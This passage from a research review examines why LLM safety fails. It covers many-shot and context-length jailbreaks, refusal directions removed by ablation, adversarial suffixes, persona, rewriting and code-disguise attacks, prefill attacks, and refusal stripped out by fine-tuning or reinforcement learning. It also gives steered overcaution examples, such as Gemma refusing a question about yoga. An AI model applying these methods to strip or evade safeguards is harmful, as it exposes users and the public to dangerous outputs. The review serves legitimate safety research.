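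Varied topics gave no consistent advantage. With Llama 3.1 70B, contexts filled with examples on a single topic worked 43 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the topic, while those filled with varied examples worked 85 percent of the time. With Qwen2.5 14B, each of the six single topics (32 to 72 percent) did better than the varied examples (14 percent). Kim and colleagues suggest that their examples may have differed in novelty from the earlier ones because theirs came from public datasets, not from an unaligned model. Discrimination was the least effective single topic with both models, which supports the earlier suspicion about it.

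The researchers then replaced the harmful examples with other text. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies, with the context filled to about 128,000 tokens in every row but the first.

| What followed the opening instruction | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the request | 3 | 10 |
| Varied harmful examples | 85 | 87 |
| Varied harmless examples | 33 | 71 |
| One harmful example, repeated | 79 | 4 |
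| One harmless example, repeated | 85 | 8 |
| Essays | 15 | 68 |
| Meaningless placeholder text | 95 | 18 |

Llama 3.1 70B was as unsafe after meaningless text as after harmful examples, which is hard to explain as learning from examples. But length alone does not explain the table. All the full contexts were about equally long, yet attack success with Qwen2.5 7B ranged from 4 to 87 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B gave no harmful replies after a full context of varied harmful examples. Longer contexts also were not always more effective. A single harmless example raised Llama 3.1 70B's rate from 3 to 83 percent, but with 128 of them the rate was only 1 percent. With essays, the rate peaked at 91 percent at about 8,000 tokens.

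The table is also limited evidence because the opening instruction was itself a jailbreak that told the model to drop its restrictions. The filler may have strengthened that attack without being able to weaken safety by itself. Kim and colleagues report results under an ordinary instruction only for contexts filled with varied harmful examples. In those tests, with a full context, Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful replies 92 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 70B did so 78 percent of the time, but the two smaller Llama models never did. At half that length, no model exceeded 10 percent. These results suggest that length is one cause of weakened safety, at least near the limit of what these models can process, but every context contained harmful examples, so the tests can't establish whether length alone is enough.

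Training may have changed which examples work as jailbreaks. Before instruction training, Llama 3.1 8B was vulnerable to harmful examples and resisted harmless ones, as in-context learning would predict. Afterwards, it resisted the harmful examples better and the harmless ones worse. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaking, so the model may have learned to refuse when the context looks like that attack, without becoming safer in long contexts generally.

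### An experiment that would separate the accounts

The two accounts make different predictions for contexts of equal length. If the model learns from the examples, attacks should succeed more often as the share of harmful examples rises, and filler should have no effect. If length is the cause, harmful examples, harmless examples and filler should work equally well, and their topic should not matter.

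A decisive experiment would use an ordinary instruction and contexts with the same number of tokens. The contexts would contain harmful examples on the request's own topic, on one other topic or on several others, with harmless examples and filler as controls. Repeating the test for every pair of topics would show whether the failure of discrimination examples was a special case.

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, carried out part of this experiment. They held the number of examples fixed, at values from 4 to 128, varied the share that were harmful, and then asked 1,404 harmful questions from three benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B generally complied more as the harmful share rose. If these models had learned only that the assistant complies, or were responding only to length, the harmful share should have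 made no difference. GPT-OSS 20B rarely complied whatever the mix.

In another test, Dai and Patel kept the number of harmful examples constant and added more harmless ones before them. Llama and Gemma complied less often as the context grew longer. By the researchers' fitted equation, going from 0 to 31 harmless examples roughly halves Gemma's odds of complying. OLMo's compliance did not change significantly, and GPT-OSS's rose very slightly. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, Gemma complied about 35 percentage points more often when the harmful ones came last than when they came first. Total length can't explain that gap, because only the order of the examples differed.

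These results are strong evidence against length as the main cause at moderate lengths, but they do not rule out an effect in very long contexts. Dai and Patel cut each example to at most 2,000 characters, so 128 of them come to at most about 64,000 tokens, half the length at which Kim and colleagues saw the sharpest rise. Harmless examples also made Llama 3.1 8B less safe in Kim and colleagues' study but safer in Dai and Patel's. A likely reason is that only Kim and colleagues used a jailbreak instruction. Harmless examples of an obedient assistant might reinforce such an instruction, but without it they mostly show an assistant behaving normally.

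Training can also affect how broadly a model generalizes from examples. Dai and Patel tested OLMo at several stages of its development. After it was trained to imitate good answers, harmless examples made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, as if it had learned that the assistant always helps. That effect disappeared after the next stage, which trained it on comparisons between better and worse answers. Intermediate versions were available only for OLMo, so other models may develop differently.

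### Does variety still help with newer models?

The best recent evidence that variety helps comes from Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*. They tested seven models that accept text and images, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. They kept the number of text examples fixed and increased the number of harm categories they covered from one to eight.

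| Model | No examples | One category | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.8 | 26.2 | 31.3 | 35.7 | 41.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 19.3 | 27.5 | 37.2 | 40.1 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 21.5 | 43.5 | 49.5 | 53.1 | 58.6 |

The percentage of successful attacks rose at every step, as it did for the other four models and for attacks with images. Examples from one category alone produced about half of the increase that eight categories produced with GPT-5.4, and about a third with Gemini 3.5. The researchers had altered the examples to make them more effective, so these rates do not apply to ordinary examples. Part of the rise may come from coverage rather than variety, because eight categories are more likely to include the topic of the request. Leaving out the request's own category, as Anil and colleagues did, would remove that possibility.

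*Self-Instruct Few-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that attack success changed little when the researchers used only examples unrelated to the final request, which points toward wider transfer. But they combined the examples with other attack techniques, and two dissimilar requests can still belong to the same harm category.

Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit of variety with a model that can be in a safe mode or a harmful one. The context changes the log-odds of the harmful mode, L:

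L = L₀ + (sum of α) − (sum of β) − Γ

L₀ is the starting value, which safety training lowers. Each harmful example adds α, and each harmless one subtracts β. Γ is a deduction for overlap, since examples on one topic provide less independent evidence than examples on different topics. In an invented case, L₀ is −3 and eight harmful examples add 0.5 each. If they share one topic and Γ is 2, L is −1 and the harmful mode has a probability of 27 percent. If they cover eight topics and Γ is 0.5, L is 0.5 and the probability is 62 percent.

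In Claude 2.0, examples about discrimination unlocked up to 68 percent of discrimination requests but failed on deception requests, even though examples about deception unlocked up to 73 percent of those. A single harmful mode would instead weaken safety uniformly. The formula doesn't include the topic of the final request, so discrimination examples should put the model in the harmful mode as much for deception as for discrimination. To fit the result, the formula would need a term for how closely the examples match the request.

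## Does refusal depend on a single direction inside the model?

A model's refusals of fraud, hate speech and weapons requests may all depend on one internal signal that an attack could suppress. Researchers look for such a signal through ablation, which means removing a direction from the model's activations and seeing what the model stops doing. Early results suggested that nearly all refusals of harmful requests depend on one direction. Later work has found several refusal directions that partly overlap.

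### Finding and removing a direction

The usual method, difference-in-means, starts with a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. Researchers run the model on both, record the activations at the same layer and token, and average each set. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one, then dividing the result by its own length, gives a direction r of length 1. To remove r from an activation x, they subtract the part of x that lies along it:

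x' = x − (x·r)r

In an invented example with only two numbers per activation, the harmful average is (6, 2) and the harmless average is (2, −1). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so r is (0.8, 0.6). If a request produces the activation x = (5, 0), then x·r is 4, the part along r is (3.2, 2.4), and x' is (1.8, −2.4). Because x'·r is zero, any later step that depends only on the part along r gives the same result for this request as for any other request edited this way. The rest of the activation is unchanged, and the activation's total length falls from 5 to 3.

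Real activations contain thousands of numbers. Researchers usually repeat the subtraction at every layer and token so that later layers cannot restore r. Removing r tests whether refusal needs it. They can also add r while the model processes a harmless request, to test whether r is enough to cause refusal.

### Thirteen models and one direction each

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues applied both tests to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, all now outdated. For each model, they computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then chose the one that worked best on another 32 of each. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Removing the direction made them largely stop refusing and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to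 list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The researchers selected each direction for its effect on refusal. They describe the finding as an existence proof, since it shows that each model has one such direction but doesn't rule out others. They also leave open whether the direction represents refusal itself or something like harm or danger.

Removing the direction had little effect on most other abilities. Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within the margin of error for all but two models. But scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The drop was 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues note that some TruthfulQA questions, such as those about conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

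Part of that loss came from an imprecise direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used an optimization method to find directions that remove refusal but change little else. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered Gemma 2 2B's TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the optimized direction lowered it to 51.4. Across seven models, the drop was 40 percent smaller on average with the optimized directions. An ablation can therefore have effects unrelated to refusal.

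### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are not harmful. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six kinds concerned safety or policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four concerned requests that the model could not properly answer:

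- Humanizing requests treat the model as a person with a body or a past.
- Unsupported requests need an ability it lacks, such as transcribing audio.
- Incomplete requests leave out necessary information.
- Indeterminate requests have no answer that anyone could establish.

The eleventh kind came from a test of mistaken refusals, where a model declines a safe request that resembles a harmful one.

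Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Joad and colleagues describe similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical in Gemma, but the directions for hate speech and help with crimes had a similarity of 0.92, while a general safety direction and the one for incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13. Sampling error cannot explain these differences, because directions built from different requests of the same kind had average similarities of at least 0.96.

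Despite these differences, adding almost any of the directions made the models refuse more. Joad and colleagues used 200 requests, half of them harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unaltered model refused half of each group. Adding any of the eleven directions at high strength made Gemma refuse at least 92 percent of both groups. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had no effect on Qwen.

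The directions were easier to tell apart at moderate strength than under the very strong push, where a ceiling effect hid their differences. In one moderate-strength test, the safety directions and the one for mistaken refusals made Gemma refuse 96 to 100 percent of the harmless requests, compared with 47 to 71 percent for the other four.

### The same refusal in different words

The choice of direction also changed the stated reasons for refusal. When Joad and colleagues added the humanizing direction to Gemma, all of its refusals of harmful requests cited its own limitations, such as being a text-based system that cannot act in the world. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76 percent of the refusals treated the request as unclear. Most of the safety directions produced refusals that mentioned harm or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama.

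The directions do not just track topics, because requests of each kind covered many subjects. As a check, the researchers rewrote safety requests to ask for something on the same subject that the model could not do. A direction built from the new versions raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Four of six such rewritings shifted the stated reason for refusing as intended.

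Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured the change in refusal wording more directly in Gemma 2 9B. They asked the model about its own instructions, which it already declined to discuss, and added a direction built from harmful requests. Words about danger, harm and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same strength produced at most 2.16. The model still refused more than 80 percent of the time, but gave a different reason. Adding the direction for questions about the model itself to harmful requests had a much smaller effect. They tested only 10 questions at each strength.

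An attack could therefore change how a model refuses without making it less safe. A test that detects refusals by searching for a few stock phrases could wrongly count this change as a loss of safety.

### What remains after removing the safety direction

Removing a direction separated the kinds of refusal more clearly than adding one. The table shows the percentage of requests each model still refused after Joad and colleagues removed a single direction derived from safety refusals.

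| Kind of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| Hate speech | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Unqualified advice | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| General safety, first dataset | 11 | 15 | 2 |
| General safety, second dataset | 15 | 43 | 17 |
| Humanizing | 45 | 40 | 47 |
| Incomplete | 34 | 11 | 15 |
| Indeterminate | 45 | 49 | 28 |
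| Unsupported | 45 | 38 | 28 |

Safety refusals collapsed in nearly every row, while the models usually still refused about 30 to 50 percent of the other requests. The researchers had chosen requests that Gemma always refused, so its refusal rate started at 100 percent. It fell by an average of 95 points for the six safety kinds and 58 points for the last four kinds. That gives an off-target ratio of 0.61, between uniform weakening and a narrow effect. Llama and Qwen received the same requests but may not have refused all of them to begin with, so the same calculation isn't possible for them.

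Another test in the paper is more reliable because it included only requests that had not been used to build any of the directions. The researchers removed a direction built from 32 refused and 32 answered requests in a safety dataset. The table gives the percentage of refusals that disappeared. Its safety column also includes requests from the test of mistaken refusals.

| Model | Safety refusals lost | Other refusals lost | Off-target ratio |
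|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.7 | 25.0 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5 | 53.3 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 7B | 92.4 | 75.7 | 0.82 |

The same kind of intervention was therefore fairly selective in Gemma and broad in Qwen. Llama's figures are less certain because the paper describes its test requests as ones that a Qwen model had refused, and Llama might have answered some of them even without the intervention.

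Mistaken refusals of safe requests also seem to depend only partly on the direction that drives refusals of harmful ones. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that removing this direction from Llama 3.1 8B cut refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 percent but reduced mistaken refusals by less. The directions for mistaken refusals differed between tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, and their average had a similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests.

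### How removing so little can have such a large effect

The collapse of safety refusals is surprising given how little of each direction the researchers removed. If a direction v has length 1 and a cosine similarity of c with r, then removing r from v leaves a length of

√(1 − c²)

Removing one direction from another leaves 92 percent of the second direction's length if their similarity is 0.4, and 80 percent if it is 0.6. In Gemma, the general safety direction has similarities of 0.51 to 0.73 with the other safety directions, so removing it would leave 68 to 86 percent of the length of each. It would leave 95 to 99 percent for the directions for humanizing, incomplete, indeterminate and unsupported requests.

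Length is a poor guide if the model's decision to refuse depends on only part of each direction. Suppose that each kind of refusal has a direction made up of a shared part and a part of its own:

v = a·s + √(1 − a²)·u

Here s is the same for every kind of refusal, u is different for each, and all of these directions are at right angles to one another. The similarity between any two kinds is then a², so a typical value of 0.5 means that a is 0.71. Removing s leaves 71 percent of the length of v. But if the decision to refuse depends only on s, the model will stop refusing, and what remains of v can affect only the wording. This would also explain why adding any of the directions works, because each one contains some of s.

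The same calculation suggests that a direction built from one kind of refusal should transfer poorly to others. Removing the hate speech direction would cut the shared part of the fraud direction from 0.71 to 0.35, which might still be enough to trigger a refusal. Averaging the directions for eleven kinds of refusal would mostly cancel the parts that differ, leaving a direction with a similarity of 0.96 to s. Removing a direction built from varied requests should therefore prevent a wider range of refusals.

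The results partly support this. In Gemma, removing a direction built from one kind of request eliminated at most 4 percent of refusals across the whole test for ten of the eleven kinds, and 14 percent for the eleventh, help with crimes. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all eleven kinds eliminated 46 percent on average, and 79 percent when the researchers chose short questions that the model had refused clearly. But in Qwen, mixtures built from five random selections of requests eliminated anywhere from 17 to 64 percent, so an ablation may fail simply because the researchers built the direction from unsuitable requests.

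The calculation also wrongly implies that removing the direction for hate speech should at least stop refusals of hate speech. In Gemma, that removal eliminated only one refusal out of 227, so the model must still have refused nearly all the hate speech requests. The direction may have captured mainly how those requests differ from ordinary ones, and little of what makes the model refuse them.

Joad and colleagues looked for what different kinds of refusal share using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation with a few features out of many thousands. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features that best distinguished refused requests from answered ones. Any two lists from the middle layer they examined shared 767 to 977 features. Adding a direction made from ten features made the models refuse, while random features had much weaker effects.

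This overlap supports a shared core but may exaggerate its size. The paper's count of 893 features in all eleven lists is impossible if some pairs share only 767. Each list also has 1,000 features, while Khindkar and Povarova report that only about 91 are active at a time in the autoencoder they used with the same model. Many listed features may therefore barely distinguish refusals from answers, and overlap among those is little evidence of a shared core.

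Khindkar and Povarova also found evidence that the parts that differ can affect whether the model refuses. When they switched off 250 features associated with harmful requests in one layer, refusals of those requests fell from 100 to 55 percent, but the model still declined every question about itself. When they switched off 250 features associated with questions about itself, refusals of those questions fell from 100 to 35 percent, but the model still refused 95 percent of harmful requests. Most of the second drop came from the model giving softer evasions instead of formal refusals, and what it disclosed changed little. Part of the first drop came from the model complying with more harmful requests. Each test used only 10 to 20 requests, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that an intervention can weaken one kind of refusal without much effect on another.

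### Several directions that work independently

Two directions at right angles can still affect each other. Removing one leaves the other unchanged at that point in the model, but later layers combine the rest of the activation nonlinearly. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a refusal direction at right angles to the usual one, the usual direction also became weaker in later layers. This is a second reason removing a small part of an activation can stop a refusal.

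They therefore used a stricter test of independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged in every layer. They found several directions that passed and still made models comply with harmful requests when removed. Each additional direction tended to work less well alone. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the attack success rate kept rising as they removed more of these directions together, and once they removed four, it exceeded the rate from removing the usual direction.

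Wollschläger and colleagues also found groups of directions that form a cone, meaning that mixing a few basic directions in any positive proportions gives another direction that controls refusal. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, and larger models seemed to support more dimensions.

These results are hard to reconcile with a single refusal mechanism, but they do not mean that models have several mechanisms that can each produce a refusal alone. If they did, removing one would have no effect. More likely, several signals add up and the model refuses when their total is high enough, or different requests rely on different signals. The searches for each direction all used the same target answers, so the signals may be less distinct than they appear.

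Training a model on more varied ways to begin a refusal can also spread refusal over more dimensions and make removing one direction less effective, according to *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026). *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found that after such removal, new versions of Qwen, Gemma and OLMo kept 5 to 37 percentage points more of their refusals than earlier versions, while Mistral Small was about the same. But the overall difference almost vanished in an adjusted analysis. What triggers refusal may also vary between models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), refusal tracked harm in two models and broader moral content in a third, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

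### Do attacks through the context use the same direction?

A user who can only write text cannot subtract a direction from the model's activations. To see whether a jailbreak prompt has a similar effect to ablation, Arditi and colleagues examined one adversarial suffix on the small model Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful requests with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. Activations at the last token aligned strongly with the refusal direction when the requests had no suffix or a random one, but the adversarial suffix reduced the alignment to about the level of harmless requests.

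They traced the drop to attention heads, the parallel units that perform attention in each layer. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the harmful request. With the adversarial suffix, they attended mostly to the suffix and contributed much less. Ben-Tov and colleagues later found that many suffixes dominate attention in a similar way, which makes it less likely that the single example was a fluke.

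Other kinds of context can have the same effect. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also found weaker alignment with the refusal direction when a model processed jailbreak prompts. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, the attack was most successful with the personality descriptions that shifted Llama 2 13B furthest along the direction. The correlation was 0.95 to 0.98, depending on the layer, but it was based on only a handful of system prompts.

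*Beyond Surface Alignment* concludes that removing the refusal direction can simulate the worst effects of a jailbreak, which goes further than the evidence supports. If an attack disguises a harmful request so well that the model classifies it as harmless, the refusal signal will be weak. The attack and a direct ablation would then look similar at the refusal direction, even though the attack caused an earlier failure, in how the model classified the request.

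Some attacks do not suppress the refusal direction. *HARC* (2026) compared three attacks and found that one, in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request, succeeded even though the refusal direction was active while the model read the prompt. An attack can also suppress a different direction. Wollschläger and colleagues designed suffixes to suppress one of their independent directions, and these worked on 36 percent of requests, about as often as removing that direction did. Because the suffixes were designed to do this, the result shows that such attacks are possible but is little evidence of how common they are.

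Arditi and colleagues' own results also provide evidence of another route. They tested models without the refusal direction on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with and without each model's default system prompt. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Model, with refusal direction removed | Default system prompt | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 |
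| Llama 2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 |

A system prompt made the largest Llama 2 model resist nearly all the requests, even though it could no longer represent the direction that supposedly controlled its refusals. The prompt must have acted through something else. If text can strengthen safety without that direction, other text may be able to weaken safety without it too. The Qwen models' default prompt gave them no such protection. It is minimal and lacks the safety guidelines in Llama 2's, but Arditi and colleagues found that the wording alone did not account for the difference.

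A direct test would be to remove the direction and then apply a jailbreak. Any further rise in compliance would have to come from another mechanism, because an attack that works only by suppressing the direction should have no effect once the direction is gone. Researchers would need to use requests that the altered model still refuses, such as the 20 percent that remained in Maskey and colleagues' study. Restoring the direction during an attack would be less informative, because adding enough of it makes a model refuse almost anything.

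Models with the same training can be vulnerable to different attacks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same safety training and tested them on about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. The prompts' success rates correlated at 0.98 between two models built from the same initial training run, but only at 0.81 between models from different initial runs, even if those runs used the same data. Of 91 attack templates, the same one was most effective on both models in only 27 percent of pairs from different runs. Finding a refusal direction in a model therefore reveals little about which contexts will suppress it.

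Removing a direction and adding a suffix may also differ in how long their effects last. Researchers remove a direction at every token, so the removal affects every request in a conversation. Arditi and colleagues measured their suffix's effect only at the last token before the model's reply. In multi-turn tests by Yang and colleagues, models attacked with a suffix in the first turn later answered only a minority of unrelated harmful questions. A suffix may therefore suppress a signal common to all harmful requests while the model reads one message, but the model may still refuse most harmful requests in the next.

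## Does a model that stops refusing still recognise harm?

A model may answer a harmful request because it no longer recognizes the harm, or because it recognizes the harm and complies anyway. An attack success rate counts both failures the same way, but the second leaves more safe behavior intact. A model that still recognizes the harm may rate the request as dangerous when asked, or stop when reminded of its rules, while a model that doesn't recognize it can do neither. According to several recent studies, recognition and refusal are separate steps inside a model, and many attacks disrupt only refusal. The evidence for this is good for some kinds of attack and poor for others.

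### Harm at one token, refusal at another

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that chat models refused far fewer harmful requests without the formatting tokens that normally sit between the user's instruction and the reply. Those tokens add nothing to the request, so the model must do something important while processing them. The researchers therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last formatting token, which ends the prompt.

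*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tested versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 on plain requests, with no jailbreak. Harmful requests that the model refused formed one cluster of activations, and harmless requests that it answered formed another. The model also made mistakes, answering some harmful requests and refusing some harmless ones. At the last token of the instruction, these mistakes lay closer to the cluster that matched their content, so a harmful request that the model answered still resembled the ones it refused. At the last token of the prompt, they lay closer to the cluster that matched the model's behavior. In a check of neighboring tokens, only the last token of the instruction sorted both kinds of mistake by harm in every model.

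The clustering could also mean that the model misjudges some requests by the end of the prompt and then acts on that misjudgment. To test this, Zhao and colleagues built a harm direction from the earlier token and a refusal direction from the later one. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. The researchers then asked the models to answer "Certainly" or "No" when asked whether a request could cause harm. Adding the harm direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

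If the model still answers "No" after the refusal direction is added, that is little evidence that its judgment is unchanged. In an example from a talk by Zhao and colleagues, adding that direction also produced "No" for a plainly harmful request, so it seems to push the model toward "No" whatever the request. A commenter on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a forum post about the paper, objected that answering "No" is not a refusal. The researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by triggering words that express refusal. The result for the harm direction is more convincing, because a direction that only caused refusals would not produce "Certainly".

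The researchers also found that harm directions varied more between categories of harm than refusal directions did. If this holds, an attack that suppresses refusal should work across many categories, while one that stops the model from recognising harm may work only for the categories it targets.

Other work also suggests that information about harm doesn't depend on refusal. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) separates harmful from harmless requests along a single direction in 12 models, including some without safety training and some whose refusals had been removed. This shows that the information is present, but not that the models use it.

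Readings at the last token of an instruction can also be misleading. Chang and colleagues trained small models and found that in 71 of 75 training runs, the harm reading mostly reflected which token ended the instruction. If harmful and harmless requests end differently, a supposed harm direction may partly measure their endings. Different endings would not easily explain why adding the direction changed the models' answers about harm, so the causal test is better evidence than the clusters.

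### Three attacks, three patterns

*HARC*, a study from July 2026, shows where in the model the harm and refusal directions separate. In Llama 3.1 8B, they were most alike around layer 12 of 32 and moved apart through layers 20 to 28. By layer 27, they were nearly at right angles, so an input could activate one without the other. *HARC* reports a similar structure in five model families.

The researchers then measured both signals at layer 27 during three kinds of successful jailbreak.

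| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning the model a persona | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewriting the request repeatedly | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Only the persona attack fits the simple account in which the model recognises harm but fails to refuse. The rewriting attack shows the opposite pattern, which is hard to explain if the refusal signal at this point determines what the model does.

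The harm signal returned during the reply, even after attacks that had suppressed it in the prompt. The researchers take this as a sign that the model recognises the harm in what it is writing. But they built the reply's harm direction by contrasting harmful replies with harmless ones, so it may track whether the text is harmful rather than whether the request was acceptable. They also measured the signal for each attack at the token where it peaked, which makes the recovery look stronger than it would at a typical token.

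They also trained models to activate the two signals together. If attacks succeed by breaking the link between recognition and refusal, this training should help most where at least one signal survives. The average success rate across four attacks fell from 43.0 to 9.2 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2 to 13.3 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. In Llama, the rewriting attack's success rate fell from 47 to 6 percent, but the success rate of the code attack, which suppresses both signals, fell only from 35 to 29 percent.

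On a test of harmless requests that sound harmful, the trained Llama's refusals fell from 10.9 to 3.5 percent, so the training did not simply make it refuse more. Ordinary refusal training on the same data raised refusals to 23.9 percent. The new method also included direct training to refuse, so the improvement can't all be credited to linking the signals, but the comparison suggests that linking them helped.

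### Jailbreaks that make a request look less harmful

An earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024), found evidence to the contrary. It tested 25 kinds of jailbreak on four chat models that are now long outdated. It derived a harm direction by comparing harmful questions with harmless versions that kept most of the same words. In most of the models, effective jailbreaks clearly lowered the harm reading at the end of the instruction. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

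However, attacks that caused larger drops did not consistently succeed more often. Hiding the request among creative writing tasks caused one of the largest drops, but the attack worked on only 33 percent of requests with Vicuna 13B. A malicious persona worked on 97 percent of requests with Qwen1.5 14B, where the drop was smaller. These attacks therefore probably do not work only by lowering the harm reading.

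Part of the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues may come from where each team measured harm. Ball and colleagues measured it at the tag that closes the instruction, which is among the formatting tokens where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal is represented. Some of the apparent loss of recognition could therefore be a loss of refusal. Ball and colleagues anticipated this problem and built a second harm direction from all the tokens of the instruction. With that direction, the drops were smaller in every model except MPT 7B, but the conclusions were similar, so the choice of token probably does not explain the whole disagreement.

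Whether the model still recognises harm also depends on the kind of attack. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks lowered the refusal reading overall, but the harm reading stayed high for only some of them. A persona gives the model a reason to comply while leaving the request readable, whereas putting the request in code or heavily rewriting it can change what it appears to be.

Even so, very different jailbreaks had something in common. Ball and colleagues measured how each type changed the model's activations, then subtracted that change while the model processed jailbreaks of other types. Attacks that had all succeeded before now succeeded only 0 to 14 percent of the time on average, compared with 57 to 71 percent after subtracting a random change of the same size. The shared effect may be the loss of refusal, which different attacks could cause in different ways. If so, restoring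 refusal would stop an attack whether or not the model had recognized the harm.

### Refusal is settled early in the reply

In a prefill attack, an attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested this on four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The models normally refused 63 to 100 percent of harmful requests, but at most 5 percent under the attack. Their harm readings at the end of the prompt necessarily stayed the same, because the models compute them before processing any of the reply.

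Weak recognition of harm did not explain why the models complied. The requests they answered under attack had harm readings about as high as those they refused without it. Recognition still had some influence under a weaker version of the attack, which left 41 of 70 requests refused. With that version, a stronger harm reading predicted refusal moderately well, scoring 0.63 to 0.72 depending on the layer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

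Kwon added the harm direction back at different points in Qwen2.5 1.5B's reply to find the point at which refusal is determined. The test covered the supplied opening and the next 18 tokens.

| Where Kwon restored the harm signal | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| First token only | 9% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole stretch | 41% |

The first half was as effective as the whole stretch, and the second half had almost no effect. Copying the internal state of the model's own refusals into the first half worked better still, restoring refusal on 74 percent of new requests, while random changes of the same size restored it on none. This helps explain why the late return of the harm signal in *HARC* does not stop a reply, since the model has already started to comply by then.

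The supplied words seem to work mainly through the model's general tendency to continue a text. When Kwon stopped early parts of the reply from drawing on those words, harmful content fell from 64 to 25 percent, even in a model without safety training, which has no learned refusal to suppress. This fits the 2023 idea of competing objectives, in which the goal of plausible continuation conflicts with the goal of safety.

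Kwon also withdrew an earlier claim that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. The claim was based on a similarity of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction. A further test varied harm and alarming vocabulary independently. Qwen2.5 1.5B refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words, but it also refused 59 percent of harmless requests with alarming words and 8 percent of those without. These mistaken refusals of alarming-sounding requests had made the two directions look more separate than they were. Zhao and colleagues report the same similarity, about 0.1, for Llama 2. They have other evidence for their argument, but Kwon's correction shows that a low similarity is weak evidence that harm and refusal are separate.

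### Removing refusal by changing the model itself

The most detailed evidence on which safe behaviors can survive the loss of refusal comes from altered models. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, removed refusal from Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in three ways:

- Fine-tuning taught the model to imitate harmful answers.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded harmful answers that the model wrote itself.
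- Ablation removed the refusal direction from the model's weights, the numbers that training sets.

None of these is a context attack, so although the results show how refusal and recognition of harm can separate, they don't show that a jailbreak separates them in the same way.

Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and ablation all raised harmful compliance to near the maximum on a five-point scale. Each model then rated the same harmful requests on how far they broke policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse and how much practical help an answer would give. The reinforcement-learned models gave about the same ratings as the originals, even though they complied with the requests. The fine-tuned models lost much of this judgment. Ablation left Llama's ratings nearly intact and partly degraded Qwen's.

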